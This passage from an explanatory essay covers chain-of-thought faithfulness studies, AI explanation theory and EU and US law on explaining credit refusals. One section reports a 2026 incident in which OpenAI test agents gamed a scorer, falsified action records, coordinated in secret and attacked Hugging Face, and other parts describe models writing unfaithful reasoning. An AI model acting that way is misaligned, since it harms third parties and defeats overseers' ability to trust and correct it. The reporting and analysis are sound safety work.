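The overall rates were 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. By Sonnet's judgement, individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor guide to its rate. The choice of method also changed the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the phrase search and seventh by Sonnet's judgement.

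The two methods probably disagree most about the professor because mentioning a fact is different from presenting it as a cause. A chain of thought might mention the professor's opinion, then discuss the chemistry and conclude that the professor is right. The phrase search would count this as faithful, but a reader would think the chemistry had decided the answer. Sonnet's judgement is therefore closer to what someone asking "why" needs, although Sonnet can also misjudge cases, and nobody labelled the cases by hand to check it.

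The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment but only 39% in Anthropic's. Young thinks that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement could all have contributed to the difference. In another experiment he cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A bank therefore can't rely on any single percentage to decide how far to trust a model's reasoning about a loan.

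An applicant who sees only the final answer may not learn about a cause that the model wrote down in its reasoning. A simple keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but final answers also tend to be shorter than the reasoning, which may account for some of it.

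Planted hints are useful because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer in advance. They show only whether the model acknowledged that cause, and a model that mentions the professor may still misdescribe everything else. Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no hint is planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested for this with ordinary questions, for example by checking whether a model defends the same answer to a question and its reverse. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments is probably not what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others in these tests, but they were not entirely faithful.

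A model can derive a false step in its reasoning from the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4. Someone reading the reasoning would wrongly conclude that Haiku had used 0.8 to reach its answer.

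### The case for reading it anyway

Researchers who use chains of thought to monitor models do not need them to be perfectly faithful. Young describes an argument that the text can still be highly informative if it correlates with the behaviour people worry about. For example, if a model's chain of thought mentions cheating in most of the runs where the model cheats and in almost none of the others, reading it is a good way to catch cheating, even if the text often gets other causes wrong.

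The text should also be more informative on hard tasks. A hint in a multiple-choice question contains the whole answer, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. But a task with many dependent steps may be too long for the model to do internally before it produces the next word. It then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes a part of the process that an investigator can observe. However, researchers have shown that models can encode information in a chain of thought in ways that a human reader would not recognise.

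Monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the text what a model is doing, can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

### Explaining an attack by its motive

Investigators relied heavily on chains of thought after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. OpenAI had given the agents security tasks and meant to keep them separate from one another. Many of the tasks were mistakenly impossible to complete, and agents that had received one began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

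Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This explanation from the intentional stance describes several days of activity in terms of one aim. It also answers a contrastive question of the kind Buijsman recommends, by explaining why the agents wanted one thing from Hugging Face rather than another.

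The agents' own words are the most direct evidence. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, in which agents discussed how to fool the scorer. The course of events also fits this explanation. The attack grew out of earlier projects to trick the scorer, and many agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for genuine solutions. Interest in Hugging Face then dropped when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer. This drop is weaker evidence, because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

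The agents' beliefs belong in this explanation. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. A description of the actual scorer therefore couldn't explain why the agents worked so hard to get around this check, but their false belief does. Zerilli's standard works well here, since the belief and the aim together make sense of much of the agents' behaviour.

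A group's aim may explain what the group did without explaining why each agent took part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. According to METR, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

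It is unclear how far anyone can trust reasoning written by agents that were trying to deceive a scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. The cases METR found were small tests, though it may have missed subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read them. That makes the stated motive more credible, but METR doesn't know why they made this assumption.

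The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. More importantly for a causal claim, they could not run the main model involved. They couldn't, for example, tell it that the scorer ignored how agents had solved their tasks and see whether it lost interest in Hugging Face. Their explanation of the motive rests only on what the agents under investigation wrote and did.

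Even if METR is right about the motive, that doesn't explain why these agents were willing to act on it. Other models might have reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped. The explanation presumably lies in training, which the investigation did not cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

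## How the purpose and the person set the detail

METR's account of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face may satisfy someone who read about the attack in the news, but an engineer who has to prevent another attack needs to know how training produced such agents. Some philosophers think the right amount of detail in any explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to do. Knowing this might also narrow the choice between the explanations that pass the philosophers' tests.

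### Different questions for different people

Humphreys's definition of opacity doesn't specify which elements of a process a person has to know. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik says they are the elements the person can cite to explain the system's output or some other element. An engineer may be able to cite high-level patterns inside a network, but a customer usually needs things like income and age.

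Zednik combines two older schemes to work out who needs which explanation. One, from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), lists the roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system. In a bank that uses a program to estimate the risk of a loan, operators enter the data and executors decide whether to lend. Decision-subjects are the applicants, and data-subjects are the earlier customers whose records trained the program. Creators build and maintain the program, and examiners check that it is lawful and safe.

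The other scheme comes from David Marr, who in 1982 described three levels for analysing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. Zednik matches these questions to the roles.

| Question | What answers it | Who mostly asks it |
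|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The output it gives for each input | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | The facts in the world that the inputs and outputs stand for, and how they are related | Executors, examiners, decision-subjects, data-subjects |
| How does it do it? | The steps between input and output | Creators |
| Where does this happen? | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Creators |

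A clerk who doesn't know that the program expects the year of birth first will get meaningless results, and needs an answer to a "what" question. A loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and an examiner needs to know whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Both have "why" questions in Zednik's sense, which is narrower than the everyday one. Answering them often means looking at the system's surroundings rather than inside it.

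"How" questions are different because two systems can give the same answers by different methods. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket as it closes, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could remove the brackets as it reads and reverse signs where necessary, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after reading the 3, a network should hold the value −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. The researchers trained another network to read off this value, and the results fitted the second method better. Someone who only wants the answer doesn't need this information, but it could help an engineer work out why the network fails on long expressions.

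A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need. The loan applicant whose arrears were a clerical error wanted to know whether the program had ever read her payment record, which is a "how" question. Zednik himself allows for some exceptions. For example, applicants may ask where a program processes their data, because data laws differ between countries.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by what they help people change. Suppose someone asks why a program labels an image as it does. Naming the features that mattered helps them change the label of similar images. Describing how often each label occurred in a dataset helps them change what the program does with other datasets. Yao also adds a social level to Marr's three levels of analysis, because some people want to know why an institution uses the program at all.

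### Explaining something to someone

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, do not use a fixed list of roles. They treat an explanation as an act of communication meant to give an audience some understanding. Understanding, in their view, is the ability to draw the right conclusions, not just knowledge of facts. Someone may have read that overheating damages computer parts and still not think to look for sources of heat after a computer breaks down.

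They define explainability relative to a conversation. A system or an output is explainable by one person to another to the extent that the first can give the second the information needed to draw certain conclusions about it. The purposes at issue in the conversation determine which conclusions these are. It therefore makes no sense to call a model explainable without saying to whom and for what. Nyrup and Robinson suggest asking these questions about any such claim:

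1. Who is the audience, and why do they need an explanation?
2. What conclusions do they have to be able to draw?
3. What information do they need for that?
4. Who is supposed to supply it?

One example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. It was correct for 88% of the patients in a separate test group, and a military hospital in Beijing has used it in its daily work. Its developers said it was easy to interpret and could reassure physicians and scientists about which predictors matter. A family deciding whether to withdraw life support might care more about how often the model has wrongly predicted that someone like their relative would not recover.

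Experts may also want less detail than one would expect. According to Nyrup and Robinson, the developers of a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that clinicians did not care what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. The clinicians did want to know what data the tool used, how the developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support.

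A listener's purpose may also become clear only as the conversation goes on. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) now describe explaining as an interaction rather than a transfer of information, and *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) treats conversation as a way of making sense of a system together. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues present a simpler version of the idea in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (2020), which includes tools that start with a short explanation and let the user open more complex ones. Nobody then has to guess the right level in advance, but users still have to recognise when they need more detail.

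### One refusal explained three times

Suppose a company's network scores job applications from 0 to 1, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5. One applicant scores 0.41. All the details here are invented. The company could write to her:

"We did not invite you because our program did not recognise either of the employers who gave you references. One reference from an employer it recognises, or a bookkeeping certificate, would have been enough. A better degree would have made no difference."

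An auditor who is looking for discrimination would need something like this:

"The program recognises 90% of employers in this country and 20% of employers abroad. It selects 30% of applicants with references from this country and 12% of otherwise similar applicants with references from abroad. In 2,000 tests, changing only the applicant's name never changed the result."

An engineer would need a third explanation:

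"The program looks up each employer in a table and passes a 0 to the network if the employer isn't listed. The network treats this 0 like a missing reference. Replacing one of this applicant's zeros with the value for a recognised employer raised her score from 0.41 to 0.63."

These explanations differ in what they cover as well as in how much detail they contain. The engineer's explanation describes how the program works but leaves out every other applicant. The auditor's covers thousands of applications without mentioning the certificate, which may be what the applicant most wants to know about. If she decides to challenge the refusal instead of applying again, she will also need the auditor's figures, although she is the same person in the same role.

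All three explanations must also be true of the same program. If replacing the zeros had left the score at 0.41, the letter to the applicant would have been wrong, however clear and helpful she found it.

### Planning a life around a hidden rule

The letter is useful to the applicant because she can act on it, and Vaassen bases his main argument for transparency on this. Nobody knows how GOV-1, his imaginary system for filling government jobs, weighs applicants' answers, so a student who hopes for such a job can't tell whether to spend a term abroad or work on her grades. She may already have made a mistake by giving up a role in the student union to take another maths course. She also can't judge how much of her family life or friendships she would have to sacrifice for this career.

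Vaassen argues that people shape their lives by preparing for important decisions, so they need to know what affects those decisions. They can't know this if the system making them is opaque to them, so using such a system for life-changing decisions undermines their ability to pursue their own goals, which Vaassen calls autonomy. On this view, making the system fairer or more accurate does not remove the problem. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to get something when they had no way to learn how to get it.

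Vaassen thinks others have largely overlooked this concern. A review by Langer and colleagues (2021) covered more than 100 texts on explainable AI and found 28 things that people want from it. Vaassen says none of them was the ability of affected people to influence outcomes according to their own goals.

Vaassen also uses the argument to justify looking for robust dependencies, which applicants have to know before they apply. Even a fact they cannot change may be worth knowing, because someone who learns that she has no chance can plan a different career. The argument is weak for trivial decisions, such as which song a program plays next.

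Vaassen accepts that telling people the criteria has drawbacks. If a degree from an expensive private university improves an applicant's chances, publishing this helps those who can pay for one. If people learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students may join only to improve their chances, and membership may then no longer be a sign of skill. Vaassen also cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts who must give reasons everyone can follow may stop using reasons that require expertise. Beaudouin and colleagues add other drawbacks, such as exposing trade secrets. The argument therefore gives a government a reason to explain GOV-1, but other considerations can outweigh that reason.

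### The smallest change for whom

Programs that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision need a formula for the size of a change, and the formula can easily fail to reflect Rudin's point that this size depends on the person. A common formula divides each change by how much that item typically varies among applicants. Suppose another applicant could have got an interview with either two more years of experience or one more certificate. If experience typically varies by four years and the number of certificates by one, the sizes are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the program would recommend two more years of experience.

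If the certificate takes three months of evening classes, most people would find it the easier option, but someone who works at night or has nobody to look after her children may be unable to attend. The formula measures how applicants differ from one another, not how hard a change would be for any one of them.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk raises a political objection to such recommendations. She distinguishes a person's power to achieve something from the power others have over that person, and argues that a counterfactual can increase both. Some local authorities in the United States use algorithms to estimate whether a child is at risk at home. If parents learned from such a system that they could keep their child by moving house or getting mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to do so, even if the advice made no sense to them.

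Current methods usually generate only a few counterfactuals, so somebody has to decide which ones people see. Pamuk considers it paternalistic for designers to choose what they think is best for the person. But if they leave the choice to a formula or to chance, they may ignore the person's interests.

Vaassen and Pamuk agree that a correct counterfactual can help someone get what they want. Vaassen proposes offering several realistic options, which would reduce the control that comes from choosing one for the person. Pamuk accepts that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. A general rule would also help, since people could use it to find options that nobody had listed. But someone who follows the rule still has to accept the system's criteria, and Pamuk wants citizens to be able to challenge those criteria.

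### Experiments on the amount of detail

More information does not always lead to more understanding, and two well-known experiments examined how the two are related. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a program that recommended music. The explanations varied in soundness, meaning how accurately they described the program, and in completeness, meaning how much of it they described. Completeness helped people understand the program more than soundness did. When explanations were simplified so heavily that they were not very sound, people found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. The study was too small to give reliable estimates, but it is some evidence that simpler explanations are not always easier to use.

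*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it calculated its prices. Those who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting the prices it would give. But participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

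The same detail helped participants predict the model's output but made it harder for them to catch its errors. This is more direct evidence that purpose matters than an invented example could be. However, the participants were estimating prices with simple models, so the results may not apply to a trained auditor who has weeks to study a large network.

Letting people ask for the detail they want may not solve the problem either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a display of explanations with a system that people could question in conversation. People understood more and trusted more with the conversational system, but they relied too much on the AI's advice with both systems. When a language model powered the conversation, they relied on the advice even more. If the purpose of an explanation is to help people decide when to reject the AI's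 advice, more trust alone doesn't show that it works.

### When tested reliability is enough

Someone who only wants to know whether to believe an output may not need to know why the system gave it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand.

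Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from its technical performance, from how scientists build and use it, and from the judgement of a research community. Durán compares this to trust in a microscope. People rely on one because it is built according to the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

Durán does not think accurate predictions are enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because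 of their face. Researchers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets well, although it was wrong about how they move.

Durán uses this case to argue against transparency, since knowing which of the network's functions produced a label does not justify believing the label. But an explanation could help here by showing that the network relied on something irrelevant in the photographs. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue similarly.

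Even if computational reliabilism is correct, it concerns whether researchers should believe an output, not what caused it. GOV-1 is assumed to be reliable, but its applicants still don't know what to do. Testing can therefore replace an explanation for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, but not for someone who wants to change its answer.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. As Vaassen reports, he pointed out that doctors often use treatments whose mechanisms neither they nor researchers fully understand. London and others also warn that if hospitals had to explain every algorithm, they might choose simpler and less accurate ones, and more patients would die. Nyrup and Robinson note that some researchers now doubt whether explanations must reduce accuracy. Even if they do, this is an argument against requiring explanations everywhere,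 not against using them for a particular purpose, such as finding out why a program misdiagnosed one patient.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, recommend explaining why a system is reliable, why it suits its task and how the hospital has adapted it to local conditions. They think neither explaining every decision nor citing a high accuracy rate clearly meets doctors' concerns. The explanation they recommend covers why the hospital relies on the system rather than why the system gave a particular output, and it would probably have satisfied the clinicians who used the sepsis tool.

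Another reply to London is based on legitimacy rather than on what doctors need. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the view that AI used for high-stakes decisions must be explainable to be legitimate. On this view, an accurate system could still be unacceptable if its users can't justify its power to the people it affects.

### Explaining the policy

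Pamuk agrees that governments have to justify their algorithms to the public, but thinks explanations of single outputs are a poor way to do it. She wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification, which would cover what the system is for, what its designers made it aim at, how well it meets that aim, and how it distributes benefits and burdens among groups. Officials would have to defend these choices by appealing to values the public can debate, such as fairness.

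Her clearest example is from the United Kingdom, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results and on how students ranked within their school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Giving such a student a counterfactual might have meant advising them to aim for a higher rank, which would have put more pressure on the people the system had treated worst. The government instead explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the overall results close to those of earlier years. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned, although Pamuk says the algorithm was legal.

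However, an explanation of one grade could also have revealed the problem. The student could not act on the counterfactual "You would have got an A if earlier students at your school had done better", so a method designed to give advice would leave it out. But it would be very informative to someone who wanted to know whether the grade was fair. Pamuk's example shows a problem with using advice on how to get a better result to judge a policy, not with explaining single outputs in general.

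Pamuk's criticism of technical disclosure has more support. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county made much of its data public, described its methods and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers have still reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tool is biased against some racial groups. According to Pamuk, officials have not publicly explained their goals and trade-offs in a way that reaches the families most affected. The technical detail was useful to experts, but it did not give those families a real chance to object.

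Pamuk accepts that disclosure helps experts find errors and gives citizens more power than complete secrecy would. She also accepts that her own proposal, a system-level justification, may leave the link between a system's inputs and outputs hard to understand, and that it works only if the public pays attention and can hold officials to account. A student would also need an explanation of her own grade to learn that someone entered her rank wrongly, because a description of the policy cannot show this.

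### Whether the right level is subjective

An example from Nyrup and Robinson suggests that the right level of detail can depend on the purpose without being a matter of opinion. Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says that Jill understands it and he doesn't, because the purpose is now to repair it. Whether he is right about Jill depends on whether she can repair the fridge, not on what he thinks of her or whether she is interested in fridges.

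The same is true of the letter to the job applicant. If its purpose is to help people reapply successfully, researchers can show it to applicants, ask them which changes would get them an interview, and check their answers against the program. The result also depends on how much the applicants already know, which is also a matter of fact. The right level of detail is therefore objective once someone has chosen the audience and the purpose, although several explanations may work equally well.

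A useful explanation can still be false. The company could tell the applicant that its program scores her commitment to the profession and that a certificate would prove it. She would get the certificate and then the interview, even though the program does not measure commitment. Yao points out that we can judge an explanation's accuracy separately from whether it produces understanding. An explanation of the refusal should pass both tests, so the purpose should guide only the choice among true explanations.

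In Nyrup and Robinson's account, the people discussing whether something is explainable choose the purpose of the explanation, and they may not include the person affected. A company that mainly wants fewer complaints might consider its letter good enough if applicants stop writing back. An applicant who suspects discrimination would disagree. Testing how well people understand the letter would not resolve this, because she and the company disagree about what it owes her.

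## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Legislators who give people a right to an explanation have to say how much it must contain, and if the wording is vague, judges have to decide. The European Union and the United States have both set requirements for credit decisions, but they require different amounts of detail.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it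 had a trade secret to protect.

The company lost in 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, but the Austrian court found that she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The company sent her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had already done enough. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was false as well as incomplete. The score she had received indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

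The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The company was also supposed to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure.

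Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least when these are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A company can therefore be covered even if it only supplies the score.

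### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court started with the words "meaningful" and "logic", which vary between the law's official languages. For "meaningful", the Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant", and the Court decided the information should be all of these. It took "logic" to mean the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to CK's data to reach its result.

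The Court then considered what the information is for. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest an automated decision and to express their view of it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore based the level of detail on the explanation's purpose and audience, as Nyrup and Robinson recommend. The Court's purpose is narrower than Vaassen's, because he also wants people to be able to plan before any decision is made about them.

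The Court concluded that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that a company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. Much of the expert's list was therefore unsuitable as an explanation for CK, even if every item on it was accurate. The company's statement about equal weighting was easy to read but explained almost nothing.

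The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the program used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. But the Court did not say how many changes a company must describe or who chooses them, so the objections to offering people a single counterfactual still apply.

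The Court found a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in the person's own case, which Vaassen treats as separate things. If the company had made a second assessment that differed from the one it showed CK, it had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal. Even a clear explanation of the assessment CK saw would not be enough.

### Trade secrets

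Austrian law generally denied people access to information about the use of their data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

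This arrangement allows different levels of detail for different readers. The formula that is no use to CK could be very useful to a judge with an expert's help, because anyone with the formula and her values can recalculate her score and compare it with what the company told her. The Vienna court wanted such a check because companies could otherwise give false information without anyone noticing. But the CJEU did not clearly give CK a right to check the explanation herself, and its comments on secret information are about weighing interests rather than checking accuracy.

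These rules could still change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The main elements of a decision

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision about them using the output of certain AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are listed in the Act's Annex III and include programs that assess people's creditworthiness. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of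 water, gas or electricity, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*.

The organisation that made the decision has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not define these elements. They presumably include the facts that most influenced the decision, regardless of whether the program or an employee considered them. Steptoe, a law firm, says the explanation also has to give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, an association of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If that is right, "our program rated you a high risk" is not enough, because people cannot properly challenge a rating without knowing what it was based on.

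Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR provides that right most clearly for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the final decision with a program's help.

It is uncertain when people can start using the right. The original *Article 113* of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to it. If the delay covers only those three sections, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system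 as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system on the list counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names the systems. Because both readings are arguable, an applicant whose case also falls under the GDPR would be safer relying on that regulation.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The adverse action rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may not just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score, even if that is true.

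The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, explains these requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include every principal reason, and each must accurately describe a factor that the lender considered or scored. If a principal reason was that the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

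However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If she reads only the first phrase, she has to guess whether her residence was too short or too long, and she can't learn from either phrase how long would have been enough.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, but one averages over applicants who only just passed and the other over all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant gets 75, with these invented figures:

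| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment record | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Years at present address | 25 | 22 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she is 20 points behind on her payment record and 10 behind on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points behind on her payment record and 25 behind on income. The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on the comparison, as Buijsman would expect, and the lender may choose either comparison. If there were three factors, the lender would probably list both income and payment record, but if there were fifty, the choice of comparison could decide which four it tells her about.

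Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on everything else in the application, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a tool such as SHAP. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but it is unclear what this means for a system to which neither method applies.

### The withdrawn circulars

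The CFPB addressed complex algorithms more directly in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. When it announced Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 concerned the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that ticking a box on this list would often not be enough.

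Neither circular is in force, because the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome. It added that it was cutting back its enforcement and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a trade publication, Liput (2026) reports that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 with much the same message in May 2026. The number and subject are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that the report may be mistaken, and it needs confirmation from the CFPB before anyone relies on it.

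The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its commentary, which still require lenders that use scoring systems to give specific and accurate reasons. The text does not appear to make an exception for a lender whose network is too complex to explain. Such a lender may face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB, but it could still face action by state authorities or private lawsuits.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. However, one change is that the regulation no longer recognises claims that a lender's neutral-looking criterion harms one group more than others, so an applicant who learns that such a criterion led to her refusal has no federal claim under the regulation on that ground. State law may still help her. Steptoe's *CFPB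 finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* mentions a 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

### One refused loan under three laws

Suppose again that a bank's program refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or is in arrears, and that an applicant earns 22,000 and has arrears. For Article 86, suppose also that a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the program's recommendation. These explanations would probably be enough:

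| Law | Explanation | What the bank could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | "Income. Delinquent credit obligations." | The income limit, and whether she has to change one fact or both |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "We used your income and payment record. With an income of 30,000 and no arrears, you would have got the loan. Changing only one would not have been enough." | The formula and the individual steps |
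| AI Act, Article 86 | "Our program recommended a refusal because of your low income and your arrears. A loan officer reviewed this and agreed." | Probably the income limit and the program's inner workings |

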